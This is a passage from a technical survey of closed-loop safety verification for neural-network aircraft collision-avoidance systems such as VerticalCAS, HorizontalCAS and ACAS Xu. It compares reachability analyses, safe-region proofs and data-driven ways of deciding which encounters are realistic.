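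If a table violates a property, a network cannot both copy the table exactly and satisfy the property. Someone has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or rules written by experts should define the correct behaviour. An engineer could remove the conflict by excluding the counterexamples from the input region, but the table's failure is not evidence that those states are unrealistic. Such evidence would have to come from the motion of the aircraft or from the advisories that could have preceded those states.

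## Can reachability analysis show which situations never arise?

Reachability analysis uses both the aircraft's motion and earlier advisories. Forward reachability starts with every state in which an encounter can begin and calculates, second by second, which states can follow. Any state outside the result cannot occur if the assumptions about starting states, pilots and intruders are true. Backward reachability starts with collisions and calculates which earlier states could have led to them.

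### How forward reachability works

The method that Julian and Kochenderfer used for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS has five steps:

1. Divide the range of states into cells, which are small boxes of similar states.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the network can give somewhere in each cell.
3. Mark all cells in which an encounter can start.
4. Move each marked cell forward by one second under each of its possible advisories, allowing every aircraft movement within set limits. All cells that the result touches are the marked cells for the next second.
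5. Repeat step 4 until a marked cell contains an NMAC or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC, the system is safe for any length of time. An engineer can then exclude the cells the program never marked without circular reasoning, because step 2 already covered every cell.

Moving a cell forward usually makes it larger. Suppose a cell contains all states in which a level intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship and the ownship is descending at 10 to 12 ft/s. The network advises a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s². One second later, the intruder is 216.1 to 228.1 ft above and the ownship is descending at 22.2 to 24.2 ft/s. If all cells are 10 ft high and 2 ft/s wide, this region overlaps four of them, and the program marks all four as reachable. These cells also contain states that the ownship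 cannot have reached, such as an altitude difference of 211 ft with a descent rate of 25.9 ft/s. The next step treats those states as reachable and moves them forward too.

Advisories add to the error when they differ within a cell. If the network advises a climb in one corner and a descent in another, the program moves the whole cell under both advisories. After many steps, the marked cells may contain a false alarm, an NMAC that no single flight could reach, because each step used a different part of a cell. Smaller cells reduce the error but increase the number of queries.

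### What the VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS proofs exclude

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells, with the smallest where the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. At first they assumed the pilot always responds with the average acceleration in the VerticalCAS model, which is 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb or descent and 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened one. When the advisory was "clear of conflict", they allowed up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. They then widened all these limits by the same amount, δ, until the proof failed.

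| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest altitude difference in the marked cells at τ = 0 | Smallest difference once the set stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft |
| 6 | 12 ft (NMAC) | – |

How much an engineer may exclude therefore depends on how precisely pilots respond. With δ = 0, the engineer could exclude every state in which the intruder is less than 390 ft above or below at τ = 0. With δ = 5, the engineer could exclude only states in which the difference is under 101 ft, so an intruder 200 ft above has to stay in. The wider limits are more realistic because, at δ = 5, they include every response to a climb or descent advisory that the VerticalCAS model allows. The failure at δ = 6 does not show that the network is unsafe, because the NMAC may be a false alarm.

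Delayed pilot responses cause more problems than imprecise ones. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a delay of up to three seconds, the marked cells included many NMACs even with δ = 0. The network sometimes reversed its advisory while the pilot was still following an older one. For example, the ownship could climb past an intruder after the system had switched to "descend", and the system would then switch back to "climb". A rule that blocks a second reversal removed these NMACs.

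The analysis of HorizontalCAS used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries and took 227 processor-hours. It proved that, given exact turns and an intruder flying straight, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally once vertical separation is lost. Relaxing these assumptions even slightly made a near midair collision (NMAC) reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to issue advisories more readily. With the new networks, no NMAC was reachable when either aircraft's turn rate could differ from the assumed rate by up to 0.2° per second. An intruder turning at 0.2° per second takes seven and a half minutes to turn 90°, and the model behind the HorizontalCAS table lets intruders turn five times as fast.

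Two other extensions failed. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the verifier took about a hundred times as long, and the networks could keep alternating between left and right turns until an NMAC occurred. With both aircraft at the same speed, the over-approximation let the intruder move closer than it really could, and the program could not rule out an NMAC.

The result also depends on the starting states. Julian and Kochenderfer included every horizontal position at τ = 80 seconds and, at each later step, intruders at the edge of the sensor range. They also tested what would happen if the system ignored an intruder for longer, as it might while avoiding another aircraft. By their formula, the proof succeeded if the system began to react when an intruder ahead was 11,600 ft away, but not if it waited until 10,000 ft.

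### Small drones

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the same method to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s. A first attempt with 6.86 million cells was inconclusive because it found possible NMACs. With 34.6 million cells and no other change, they proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 ft apart horizontally when vertical separation is lost, so the NMACs in the first attempt must have been false alarms. The finer grid took about four hours per network, compared with three for the coarse one.

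Irfan and colleagues also analysed the lookup table that the networks imitate, and repeated both analyses for encounters that begin at the same altitude. The table below gives the horizontal separation they could guarantee. A value under 500 ft means the proof failed.

| Turn-rate error allowed | Network, all starts | Lookup table, all starts | Network, same-altitude starts | Lookup table, same-altitude starts |
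|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° per second | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,601 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1° per second | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2° per second | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |

If both aircraft start at the same altitude, the intruder first comes into range 36,656 ft away, and the ownship has plenty of time to turn. An intruder that climbs or descends towards the ownship's altitude may already be close horizontally. Excluding these intruders would make the results look much better, but aircraft do climb and descend through each other's altitudes.

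The networks seem to perform better than the lookup table in most columns. However, these numbers are lower bounds, and over-approximation may have reduced the networks' numbers and the lookup table's by different amounts.

The study also shows that flawed individual decisions need not lead to a collision. Irfan and colleagues checked whether each network gives the table's advisory throughout regions where the neighbouring table entries all agree. For one network, this held in only 67% of the sampled volume, but the closed-loop proof still succeeded at the speeds they chose.

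### Forward results for the ACAS Xu prototype

The two studies above check for an NMAC once per second, so they could miss one that begins and ends between checks. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues avoided this problem by bounding the aircraft's positions throughout each second. They also ran the verifier only on boxes that flights could reach, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer had run it on every cell.

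Clavière and colleagues analysed the five ACAS Xu networks that apply when both aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flew at 700 ft/s, and the intruder flew in a straight line at 600 ft/s. Each encounter began when the intruder came within 8,000 ft of the ownship. They divided the circle at that distance into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting cells, and followed each cell for up to 20 seconds. If the proof failed for a cell, they split the cell into eight parts and tried again, at most twice. After 12 days on 24 processor cores, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states.

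The other 9.7% may contain network faults or false alarms. False alarms are possible because the program limited computing time by merging boxes whenever it had more than five, and each merger added states that no flight reaches. But no network could have achieved 100%, because some of these starting states leave too little time to turn away. An intruder flying head-on covers the 8,000 ft in about six seconds, and the first advisory takes effect after one second. By a simple calculation, even a strong turn then moves the ownship only about 480 ft sideways before the aircraft meet.

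The short sensor range partly explains this. The networks accept intruders up to 60,760 ft away, and with a longer-range sensor they might have turned the ownship much earlier. Many of the starting states that failed might then never arise. But an engineer could not exclude these states for a drone whose sensors reach only 8,000 ft.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues tested the same five networks in ten scenarios. Each scenario had fixed speeds and headings and began with the aircraft at least 43,736 ft apart. The ownship's position could vary by 5,000 ft either way along one axis and 200 ft along the other. Two programs, nnenum and NNV, found all ten safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per scenario and NNV took about 39 hours.

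In one scenario, the aircraft positions simulated by the two programs differed by up to about 1,100 ft because small numerical differences had led to different advisories. nnenum also approximated the aircraft's motion from simulations, which gives a weaker guarantee than a strict over-approximation unless the error is bounded.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose their scenarios partly for realism. In nine of the ten, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules normally keep aircraft flying in opposite directions at least 1,000 ft apart vertically. The US rule they cite assigns odd thousands of feet to headings from 0° to 179° and even thousands to the rest. This makes exactly head-on encounters at the same altitude less likely, but it does not exclude nearly head-on ones. For example, aircraft on headings of 5° and 175° are assigned the same set of altitudes,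 although their headings differ by 170°. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not claim to cover all encounters, and they included one head-on case.

### Tracing collisions backwards

Collisions occupy a tiny part of the state space, so starting the analysis from them can be quicker. Bak and Tran did this for all ACAS Xu speeds at once. They first changed the system to round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before running a network, which they call state quantization. As with Jia and Rinard's input rounding, one run of a network then gives its decision for every state in a small region.

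Their program works as follows:

1. It divides all NMAC states into partitions.
2. It moves a partition back by one second, assuming a particular previous advisory.
3. It runs the networks on every rounded state in the result and keeps only those in which a network gives that advisory.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the states that remain. If none remain, no flight can reach the partition. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart in one of them, the program has found a complete path from a normal start to an NMAC.

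Step 3 removes most of the earlier states. If a path to a collision requires the ownship to turn left, but the network advises a right turn, that path is impossible. States that never appear in the trace cannot lead to an NMAC in the rounded system, so nobody has to check the network's decisions there.

For the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5°. The NMAC states then form 1,267,200 partitions:

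$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2$$

The factors are the ownship's positions, speeds, and headings, the intruder's speeds, the previous advisories, and whether the aircraft stay at the same altitude or approach each other vertically. The intruder's heading is not a separate factor because only the relative direction matters.

The program usually found a path to an NMAC in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then simulated the same encounter with the original networks and no rounding. An NMAC still occurred, which ruled out a false alarm. In other parts of the analysis, they made the rounding finer until they found further real cases.

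| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | the ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, ends up on nearly the same heading, and the intruder overtakes it within 309 ft |
| 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | the ownship is moving clear, but the networks turn it back into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | the ownship keeps turning right for too long and is 498.5 ft away when vertical separation is lost |
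| 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | the advisory changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the NMAC |

In the last encounter, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. Its direction, θ, jumps from −180° to 180°, although the intruder has hardly moved. These two values describe the same situation but lie at opposite ends of the input box. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the NMAC.

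### Are these encounters realistic?

Bak and Tran took their speed limits from the networks' training ranges, and they expect the system to be safe throughout those ranges. They call the second encounter "particularly concerning" because the system causes the NMAC. They describe some of the speeds as extreme but do not estimate how often such encounters would happen in real traffic.

An airliner cruises at roughly 800 ft/s, so the intruders in the first three encounters are probably military jets. A meeting between such a jet and a 68-knot drone is rare but physically possible. Verification could exclude it only if the operating conditions kept fast jets out of the drone's airspace, or if a regulator accepted that such meetings are too improbable to matter. The third encounter is also only 1.5 ft short of a safe separation.

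The fourth is much harder to dismiss as unrealistic. Many turboprops fly at 231 knots, and so do jets approaching an airport. Below 10,000 ft, where a 66-knot drone would probably fly, US rules allow most aircraft to fly at up to 250 knots. The encounter also begins in an ordinary way, with two aircraft flying straight at the same altitude, ten nautical miles apart.

The backward analysis found an NMAC with an intruder less than half as fast as any in the unsafe encounters found by random simulation. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, and the slowest intruder in any unsafe one flew at 928 ft/s. From those simulations alone, an engineer could reasonably have concluded that only near-supersonic intruders are dangerous and removed them as unrealistic.

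### What each direction assumes

| Analysis | Starting states | Speeds | Ownship's response | Intruder | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, forward | all cells at τ = 40 s; largest altitude differences at any time | vertical rate up to 2,500 ft/min | accelerations within 5 ft/s² of the average | level | no limit |
| HorizontalCAS, forward | all cells at τ = 80 s; edge of sensor range at any time | one pair | exact, or within 0.2° per second after retraining | straight, or turning at up to 0.2° per second after retraining | no limit |
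| small-drone prototype, forward | all cells at τ = 100 s; edge of sensor range at any time | one pair | within 0.1° per second | straight, or turning at up to 0.1° per second | no limit |
| ACAS Xu, forward from 8,000 ft | intruder entering sensor range, same altitude | one pair | exact, after one second | straight | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu, ten scenarios, forward | ten small regions, same altitude | one pair per scenario | exact | straight | set number of decisions |
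| ACAS Xu, backward | anywhere beyond 60,760 ft | full range | exact and immediate | straight | no limit |

The last analysis covers the most speeds but makes some of the strongest assumptions about behaviour. The direction of an analysis does not determine which speeds it covers or what behaviour it assumes. A backward analysis could allow for slow pilots and turning intruders, but many more situations could then lead to each NMAC.

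If the starting states turn out to be incomplete, engineers have to rerun a forward analysis from the missing ones, and cells it had excluded may become reachable. A backward trace is easier to reuse because it includes every state from which the rounded system reaches an NMAC. If an engineer learns that sensors sometimes detect intruders only at 20,000 ft, the trace already contains the dangerous states at that distance. Bak and Tran did not count those states as failures because their encounters all begin beyond 60,760 ft.

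The backward method was also much faster in Bak and Tran's one comparison. They analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the two speeds used for HorizontalCAS and proved safety for all 38,400 partitions in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of HorizontalCAS had taken 227 processor-hours. The proofs are not equivalent, because Julian and Kochenderfer included encounters that begin with the aircraft close together horizontally, and their system does not round its inputs.

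Bak and Tran also check for an NMAC only once per second. This matters most for their proof at ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s can cross the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC zone in 0.42 seconds, so an NMAC could occur between two checks. They say existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

Assuming that the intruder flies straight leaves out most of the dangerous encounters, so an exclusion that holds under that assumption may fail when the intruder turns. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes eight closed-loop test cases, the last of which, T8, varies the intruder's starting position, the heading and both aircraft's speeds. In a million simulations of T8 at equal altitude, 8 ended in a near mid-air collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with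 between 411 and 599 when it turned continuously at 1.5° or 3° per second. These are not accident rates, because few real aircraft circle for minutes at a time and the simulations drew all speeds with equal probability.

Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools of 2023 could not verify T8 in full. No tool can prove T8 for the existing networks, because the simulations already contain NMACs. A tool could only separate the safe starting states from the unsafe ones. Sheikhi and Bak also suggest harder versions with position errors of 100 ft, imprecise turns, and delays of up to a quarter of a second.

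Some programs calculate reachable sets that are only probably complete. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combined nnenum with Verse, which uses simulations to estimate how far nearby flights can drift apart. The resulting bound holds only with high probability. A state outside such a set is unlikely to occur, and excluding it requires the same justification as excluding any other improbable situation.

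### Work from 2026

The standard ACAS Xu benchmark, as Ladner and colleagues describe it for 2026, still tests only single decisions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 proofs as early closed-loop guarantees for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, but those proofs do not apply to the newly trained networks in that study.

Other researchers are studying backward reachability more generally. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that no known algorithm calculates exact backward sets at scale. Its method finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states from which the system could enter a target set in one step. These values form a box that contains all of those states. The method then searches for the largest part of the box from which the system is certain to enter the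 target.

If the target is the set of NMACs, an engineer can exclude states outside the box, because they cannot lead to an NMAC in the next step. States in the inner part are certain to lead to one, so they are not false alarms. The states in between remain undecided. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of backward set with forward analysis, and reports that its algorithms significantly outperform earlier ones on a set of benchmarks.

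## Can verification be confined to states where the decision matters?

The backward trace by Bak and Tran runs the networks to find which states can lead to a collision, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining. Genin and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory classified states without running a network, using only the limits on how both aircraft can move. They looked for the states in which the ownship's next action determines whether it can still escape.

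### Safeable, critical, unsafe and fail states

Genin and colleagues used a simplified two-dimensional game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed. In each time step, the ownship chooses a vertical acceleration of up to 0.2 pixels/s² in either direction, and the intruder chooses one of up to 0.15 pixels/s². The intruder tries to hit the ownship, which tries to escape while changing altitude as little as possible.

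They divide the states of this game into four classes, always assuming the worst possible intruder:

- **Safeable:** whatever the ownship does now, it can still avoid the intruder in the next step.
- **Critical:** it can still avoid the intruder in the next step, but only if it chooses a suitable action now.
- **Unsafe:** no action now guarantees that it can.
- **Fail:** a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

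For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, each step lasts one second, and the ownship needs a gap of 10 pixels when they meet. If the ownship accelerates as hard as it can and the intruder follows at its own maximum acceleration, the gap grows to 0.025*t*² pixels in *t* seconds.

| Time left | Gap the ownship can guarantee | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 22.5 pixels | safeable: after any action, it can still guarantee 21 |
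| 20 s | 10 pixels | critical: after one wasted second, it can guarantee only 9 |
| 15 s | 5.6 pixels | unsafe, although the gap would be 22.5 if the intruder flew straight on |
| 5 s | 0.6 pixels | fail: the gap would be only 4.4 even if the intruder accelerated away |

If an encounter starts in a safeable or critical state, checking the network in the critical states is enough to rule out collisions. Every action in a safeable state leads to another safeable or critical state. In a critical state, only some actions do, and the verifier checks that the network chooses one of them. If the network passes this check, the aircraft never enter an unsafe or fail state, and therefore never collide, because all collisions are fail states.

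### A test on 23 million cubes

Genin and colleagues trained a small network for this game, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, using relative altitude, relative vertical speed and the time until the aircraft come into horizontal conflict.

The boundaries between the classes are curved, so the researchers approximated them with one constant value per cube, chosen so that no critical state was left out. Only 185,000 cubes, or 0.8% of the total, could contain a critical state. The researchers then used Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic formulas, to check whether the network always chose a safe acceleration in these cubes.

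Z3 verified 21,400 of the 185,000 cubes, about 12%. Over 90% of the others contained a counterexample, so most of the failures to verify came from real faults in the network.

In a random sample of scenarios, only 9.9% entered a critical cube. In the rest, no decision by the network could have removed the ownship's last way to avoid a collision. The 9.9% figure is not a collision rate, and it depends on how the researchers sampled the scenarios. It suggests that about nine tenths of random simulation runs could not reveal a dangerous decision.

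The restriction reduced the number of cubes to check by a factor of 125, but it does not make each check easier. Teuber and colleagues tried the same technique on a larger network, which has four layers of 64 neurons and keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. Z3 had not finished after 50 hours.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

For a real collision-avoidance system, the first task is to work out which advisories are safe in which states. Jeannin and colleagues did this for ACAS X by calculating a safe region for each advisory, containing all intruder positions for which no NMAC can occur as long as the pilot obeys that advisory.

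The calculation assumes the weakest response that still complies with the advisory. As in the correction to the VerticalCAS altitude limit, the height gained is the advised climb rate multiplied by the time, minus the shortfall while the ownship accelerates to that rate.

For a climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), the model assumes an acceleration of at least a quarter of g, or about 8 ft/s². An ownship that starts in level flight is then 211 ft higher after ten seconds. If a level intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally at that moment, the climb is safe as long as the intruder is less than 111 ft above the ownship's starting altitude. If the ownship was descending at 1,500 ft/min when the advisory came, it is only 95 ft above its starting altitude after ten seconds, and the intruder has to be at least 5 ft below that starting altitude for the climb to be safe. A pilot who climbs harder than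 required only increases the separation.

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. They proved that no NMAC can occur if the intruder is in the safe region of the first advisory at the start and of each new advisory when the system issues it. The proof leaves quantities such as the pilot's acceleration as symbols, so it holds for any values. But it assumes perfect sensors, an ownship that does not turn, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed.

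"Clear of conflict" needs a different definition of safety because it contains no instruction to the pilot. Jeannin and colleagues count it as safe if some advisory will still be safe one second later, whatever the pilot does until then with acceleration up to g/3. In one of their counterexamples, the table gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min. If the pilot begins to climb during the next second, an advisory to descend at the end of that second comes too late to prevent an NMAC, but the same advisory one second earlier would have prevented it.

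Checking one point of the table against these safe regions takes only simple arithmetic. At 15.2 billion points, or 2.3% of the table, the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory was. One of these cases exposed a fault in how the table estimated horizontal timing, which the ACAS X developers then began to correct. Other cases may be false alarms, because the safe regions assume that the pilot follows one advisory forever, but ACAS X can later strengthen or reverse its advice.

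Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allow for one change of advisory. They call an advisory "safeable" if an aircraft can safely follow it for a limited time before switching to another. Genin and colleagues instead use the word for a state in which every action is acceptable.

### Straight edges and an impossible requirement

Julian and colleagues used the Reluplex program to check the VerticalCAS networks. They searched for critical states in which a network gives the wrong advisory, meaning one that is not safeable even though another would be.

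The straight segments that replace the curved edges can only enlarge the region in which an advisory counts as unsafe, so they can add false alarms but cannot hide a fault. Any approximation of the omitted region of hopeless states must instead err on the side of making it too small, because a region that is too large would exclude states from which a collision can still be avoided.

The search found 3,957 counterexamples. In 2,605 of these, about two thirds, the network wrongly answered "clear of conflict". For encounters that had been clear of conflict until then, the counterexamples were most common about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

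Many counterexamples lie where the network switches from "climb" to "descend". The region where climbing is unsafe and the region where descending is unsafe can meet at a single point, with no other safeable advisory nearby. The network would have to switch at exactly that point to pass verification. Julian and colleagues consider this too strict because a network only approximates the table, so its boundary will always be slightly off.

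One proposal is to verify only states with at least two safeable advisories, which would give the network a small area in which to switch between them. This would exclude states with only one safeable advisory, where a wrong choice is most likely to be fatal. A safety proof would therefore also have to show that flights starting elsewhere never enter those states.

### How one query can cover unlimited time

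The invariant method of Teuber and colleagues is called VerSAILLE and builds on proofs like the one for ACAS X. From the proven rules and their invariant, it produces a query about the network alone:

$$\text{if the state is in the invariant, the network's output obeys the rules.}$$

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a car on a line. The car is at position $p$ and must never reach zero. Its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly and decides again after at most $T$ seconds. The rule is to choose only velocities with $p + Tv > 0$, and the invariant is $p > 0$. The query for a network $N$ is therefore whether

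$$p + T\,N(p) > 0 \quad\text{for every } p > 0.$$

With $T = 1$, a network that outputs $-p/2$ passes, because half the distance always remains. A network that always outputs −1 fails, because it reaches zero from any position up to 1.

The query covers only one decision, but the result holds for unlimited time because the rule keeps the car at a positive position, where the query also covers the next decision. There is no need to calculate where the car goes, which a forward reachability analysis would require.

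The method also concentrates on critical states without first classifying states. If the rules permit every action in a state, no network output can break them, so the query holds there automatically. Hopeless states are outside the invariant, so the query does not cover them.

### How Mosaic handles curved conditions

For VerticalCAS, Teuber and colleagues took the rules and the invariant from the work of Jeannin and colleagues. The edges of the safe regions are parabolas, and the resulting queries combine up to 112 separate conditions with "and" and "or". The verifier nnenum accepts neither the curves nor such complicated combinations. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which breaks up each query in four steps:

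1. It adds linear approximations of every curved condition and keeps the exact condition for later.
2. It cuts the input region into pieces that do not overlap, and collects all the forbidden outputs for each piece in one query.
3. nnenum finds every part of a piece in which the network might give a forbidden output. No neuron is undecided within such a part, so the network is a linear function there.
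4. Z3 checks this linear function against the exact curved conditions and discards false alarms.

The last step makes the method complete. It is also much easier than giving Z3 the whole network, because the formula has at most one unknown per network input, regardless of the number of neurons.

Step 2 avoids repeated work. For example, a property might have seven forbidden combinations of inputs and outputs spread over three pieces of the input region. Checking each combination separately takes seven runs of the verifier, some of them over the same inputs, while Mosaic needs only three runs.

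For the VerticalCAS network used after an advisory to strengthen the descent to 2,500 ft/min, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries. Writing out every combination of conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion, but almost all of these are contradictory, for example because they require an altitude to be both above and below the same limit. Only about 66,700 combinations are possible, so the grouping in step 2 reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 3.5, and the rest of the reduction comes from discarding contradictions.

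### Two VerticalCAS networks pass and six fail

Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of the nine VerticalCAS networks, leaving out the one that runs when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The whole analysis took about 28 hours on a laptop processor.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First counterexample after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
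| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

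The number of regions does not measure how unsafe a network is, because the regions differ in size and a network with more undecided neurons splits the same area into more of them. Together, the regions contain every violation within the limits of the analysis, whereas Reluplex returned at most one counterexample per query. Engineers can use these regions for retraining. For the car-following network, Teuber and colleagues started more of the training runs in the counterexample regions. After two rounds of retraining, they could prove the network safe everywhere except at very short distances.

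In one of the VerticalCAS counterexamples, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. If the ownship is climbing at exactly 1,500 ft/min and the pilot immediately accelerates downwards at g/3 until it is descending at 1,500 ft/min, it ends up 34 ft below its starting altitude after six seconds. Without the reversal, it would have been 150 ft above.

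The two positive results hold only under several conditions:

- **The intruder flies level.** In a less complete search with climbing and descending intruders, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well.
- **The check ignores "clear of conflict".** A network that always gave this answer would pass, although it was the most common wrong answer that Julian and colleagues found.
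- **τ is between 6 and 40 seconds.** The check does not cover a change of advisory in the last six seconds. In that time, a climb at 1,500 ft/min can move an ownship in level flight by 111 ft, which is enough to cause or prevent an NMAC.
- **The encounter starts inside the invariant.** A flight normally begins with "clear of conflict", so the first real advisory comes from the network that Teuber and colleagues left out.

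The system also changes networks whenever the advisory changes. If the "do not climb" network correctly advises a descent, the next decision comes from a network that failed verification. The two proofs therefore do not show that VerticalCAS as a whole is safe, even for level intruders, since every network a flight can use would have to satisfy the rules.

One of the two proofs needed the exact check in Mosaic's last step. With linear approximations alone, the "do not climb" network still had apparent counterexamples, all of which were false alarms.

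### When the real aircraft breaks the model

The invariant is only as reliable as its model of how the aircraft move. Suppose the ownship is level, a level intruder is 100 ft above it, and horizontal separation will be lost in ten seconds. The system advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min. The rules permit this because the ownship will be 111 ft above the intruder by then if the intruder stays level. But if the intruder now starts to climb at 500 ft/min, it gains 83 ft in that time and the ownship passes only 28 ft above it.

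The encounter leaves the safe region as soon as the intruder starts to climb. A good network could still reverse the advisory and send the ownship below the intruder, but the proof does not show that this network would, because the verifier checked the network's decisions only for states inside the invariant and only for intruders in level flight.

The mismatch can also be between the model and the simulator. Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a network that drives a car on a highway, using other researchers' simulator. Their formal model assumed that braking slows the car, but the simulator's "brake" action only lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and accelerate. A proof based on the model would not have applied to that car, so they trained new networks that controlled the brakes directly.

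One of these networks had no crashes in 1,000 test runs in which the car in front braked hard, but the verifier found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations that started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car in front. In 40 cases, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the safety proof had ruled out. This happened because the simulator calculated motion in time steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, these 40 crashes disappeared, but almost all of those caused by the network remained.

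Work that builds on or cites VerSAILLE now extends beyond vehicles. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes VerSAILLE as particularly relevant work on safety over unlimited time.

For aircraft, one remedy is to prove which regions are safe when the intruder manoeuvres. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The intruder may change its vertical speed, and in one version its direction, at any time within fixed limits. The proofs show that if the ownship starts in the safe region, it always has a manoeuvre that avoids the intruder.

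This covers many more real encounters, but the safe regions have to allow for the worst-case intruder, so fewer advisories count as safe and a network has more ways to fail. The proof also requires a limit on the intruder's vertical acceleration, so it does not cover aircraft that exceed it.

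## Can data decide which encounters are realistic?

Records of real flights are an obvious source for a limit on the intruder's acceleration. An engineer may want to treat any acceleration above the highest value in the records as unrealistic. The engineer could also filter combinations of inputs this way, keeping those that occurred in real flights, allowing for some gaps in the records, and excluding the rest.

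### Drawing a region around recorded flights

The simplest region is again a box, bounded by the smallest and largest recorded values of each input. A convex hull is tighter. It is the smallest region without dents that contains every recorded point, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.

The curved relation in the network that Liu and colleagues studied shows how a hull can go wrong. Suppose the ownship is 10 km from its starting point. Its distance from the planned route is then 10 km times the sine of the angle, at the starting point, between the route and the line to the ownship. Three flights have been recorded:

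| Angle | Distance from route | Can it happen? | In the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 km | yes (recorded) | yes |
| 30° | 5 km | yes (recorded) | yes |
| 90° | 10 km | yes (recorded) | yes |
| 45° | 6 km | no | yes |
| 45° | 7.1 km | yes | no |
| 150° | 5 km | yes, but rarely | no |

The hull is a triangle that covers 5 to 6.25 km at 45°, so it contains an impossible point and excludes the real one. More records between 0° and 90° would bring the real point inside but would never remove the impossible one, because a hull includes the space between the curve and the straight line joining its ends. At 150° the ownship is behind its starting point, perhaps because it had to turn back soon after setting off. The hull will exclude such flights until someone records one.

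A density estimate avoids including the empty space between recorded points. It spreads each point into a small hill of probability, adds up the hills, and keeps the places where the total exceeds a threshold. The resulting region can follow a curve or have holes, but raising the threshold removes the rarest flights first.

Copulas, which Stefani and colleagues suggest for relations that physics does not fix exactly, separate the distribution of each variable from the way the variables vary together. For two variables,

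$$F(x,y) = C\big(F_X(x),\,F_Y(y)\big),$$

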